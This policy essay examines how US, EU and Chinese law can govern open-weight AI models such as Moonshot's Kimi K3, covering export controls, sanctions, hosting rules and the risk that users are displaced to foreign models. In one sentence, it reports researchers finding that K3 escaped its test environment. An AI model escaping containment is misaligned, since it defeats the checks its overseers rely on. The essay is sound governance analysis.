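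Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate, and the think tank CEPA notes that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model and limit how many people can run the largest ones, but they do not affect a copy that someone is already running. Even the effect on training is uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, observe that China's AI gap narrowed during three years of chip restrictions.

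### What American and European law can do about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights later that month. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one general index ranked it third among all models and another second, although Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. According to MacCarthy, cybersecurity researchers found that K3 had escaped its test environment but had not broken into anyone else's systems.

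A US or EU testing duty would have applied to different parts of this release with very different force.

| Activity | What US or EU law can do |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes the weights from China | Little directly; regulators can threaten its access to their markets |
| Moonshot sells hosted access to local customers | Set conditions, fine the company or stop the sales |
| A local host distributes the files | Order it to stop |
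| A local business builds K3 into a product | Require testing, documentation or a different model |
| A local resident runs K3 privately | Forbid it, with little chance of detecting most breaches |
| A foreign host supplies foreign users | Almost nothing |

The EU has the clearer legal claim because the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider must first appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. But a representative only gives regulators someone to contact, and a fine has little effect on a company with no European assets or customers.

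American officials responded to K3 with trade threats. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Putting a foreign company on the Entity List makes it harder for the company to obtain US technology, but does not forbid Americans to download what it gives away. Some experts doubted the accusation's importance. Uren cites Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who thought that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

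Sanctions are also weak because the emergency-powers statute behind most of them bars controls on informational materials. Federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say that Chinese support for open weights exploits the lack of any US legal tool for regulating published weights.

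Congress could pass a law on dangerous models that, like its TikTok law, puts the duty on app stores and hosting companies, which American courts can easily reach. It would be less effective than the TikTok law because a downloaded copy of K3 would work just as well after hosts removed the model. An app soon stops being useful once it is cut off from its servers and updates.

### China's moves to restrict its own releases

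China may limit its developers' releases for its own reasons. By late July 2026, its Commerce Ministry had called in three developers (Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreigners' use of their best models. The most drastic option was to ban publishing such models, according to Reuters reporting that CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes. In August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use.

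On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls that included 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

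The Chinese draft covers deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but it excludes access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order in June did the reverse by restricting hosted access. The Chinese approach better reflects how much control a company keeps, because a company can still cut off foreign users of its API.

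So far these plans have not ended open releases. Z.ai made GLM-5.3's weights public while the draft was pending, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet releases continued. Legislators elsewhere should not count on Beijing to solve the problem. China's restrictions may also serve purposes other than public safety, since a model reserved for domestic use could still help China's security services.

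### The industry letter and the displacement argument

The prospect of American restrictions on Chinese models prompted the July industry letter in defence of open weights. Nvidia organised it, Masnick reports, and Google and OpenAI joined only after their absence made the news. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories on one early version, before Amazon joined. The signatories argue that people will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not by one frontier model. CEPA adds that they do not want policymakers to confuse distillation with theft. They would deal with real misappropriation through targeted laws and contracts instead of broad restrictions on a common technique.

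The letter's warning leads to the displacement argument, that restricting American models pushes users towards models that nobody supervises. A company that switches from a hosted service to its own copy of a Chinese model loses that service's logs, filters and account checks. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the June order as an example. One day after it, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

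The order gave customers a good reason to want a model that no government could switch off overnight. But it cannot explain most of the growth in Chinese models, which began well before June. Price is a simpler explanation. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, so the order affected its marketing more than its decision to develop an open model. OpenRouter's customers use it to choose among many models, and may not be typical of businesses.

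The phrase "less supervised" also needs qualifying. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers an AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But those checks apply to services inside China and do not cover an American who runs the weights at home.

Free Chinese models may also make users dependent on the companies that release them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares these releases to Huawei's strategy in telecoms: give the weights away, sell the products around them, and profit from customers who cannot easily leave. This is a reason for the United States to keep good American open models available, but not to exempt dangerous ones from testing.

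### Acting alone

MacCarthy thinks a country can ban dangerous open models even if others do not. Most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all these companies. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid them. He compares such a ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

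His argument works best for the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run them. He goes too far in saying that criminals would have to use these platforms, because anyone can share files privately and run smaller or compressed models at home. The comparison with abuse material is also imperfect, because US courts do not treat that material as protected speech, and even possessing it is a crime. A ban on possessing weights would need much stronger justification, and enforcing it would mean searching people's computers. A workable ban would therefore apply to hosts, large cloud providers and businesses, even though some private copies would remain.

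Opponents reply that even a successful ban only moves releases elsewhere. An American start-up could relocate, or simply lose its customers to a foreign rival whose weights remain available. How much this matters depends on how soon a foreign equivalent appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model would cause net harm of 10 a month until an equally dangerous foreign model is public, and no extra harm after that. Suppose also that blocking it leads some users to adopt the foreign model, at a cost of 2 a month for the rest of a 24-month period. If the foreign model arrives after *m* months, blocking is worthwhile only if:

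> 10*m* > 2 × (24 − *m*)

This is true when *m* is greater than four. For general ability, *m* is currently about zero for American open-weight developers, because by Raschka's December estimate their best model was 84 days further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. Blocking its release would achieve little. But an American model could have a specialised ability, for instance in virology, that no foreign developer was likely to match for years. Blocking that release could be well worth it even if no other country did the same.

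A legislature can reduce displacement by applying the same commercial rule to every model:

> No one may commercially host a covered model, or sell a product built on it, until the regulator has adequate test results for the model, regardless of where its developer is based.

MacCarthy supports conditions of this kind partly because they would give the United States leverage in talks with China. They would also stop a foreign developer from gaining an advantage in the US market by skipping the tests. If a developer like Moonshot refused to cooperate, a public institute could download the weights and run the tests itself, much as AISI and Anthropic have already tested Chinese models. But the institute could start only after publication, when private users could already have copies. Businesses would also have to wait for the results, so the institute would need deadlines like those for domestic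 releases.

Only an agreement among the countries where developers work could ensure that models are tested before publication for dangers that a single private copy can cause. MacCarthy thinks China and the United States could cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as their police forces already do against online fraud. China's proposed controls on malicious-code technology suggest some common interest. But an agreement between the two would not cover everyone who can publish a capable model. For example, two days after the June order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
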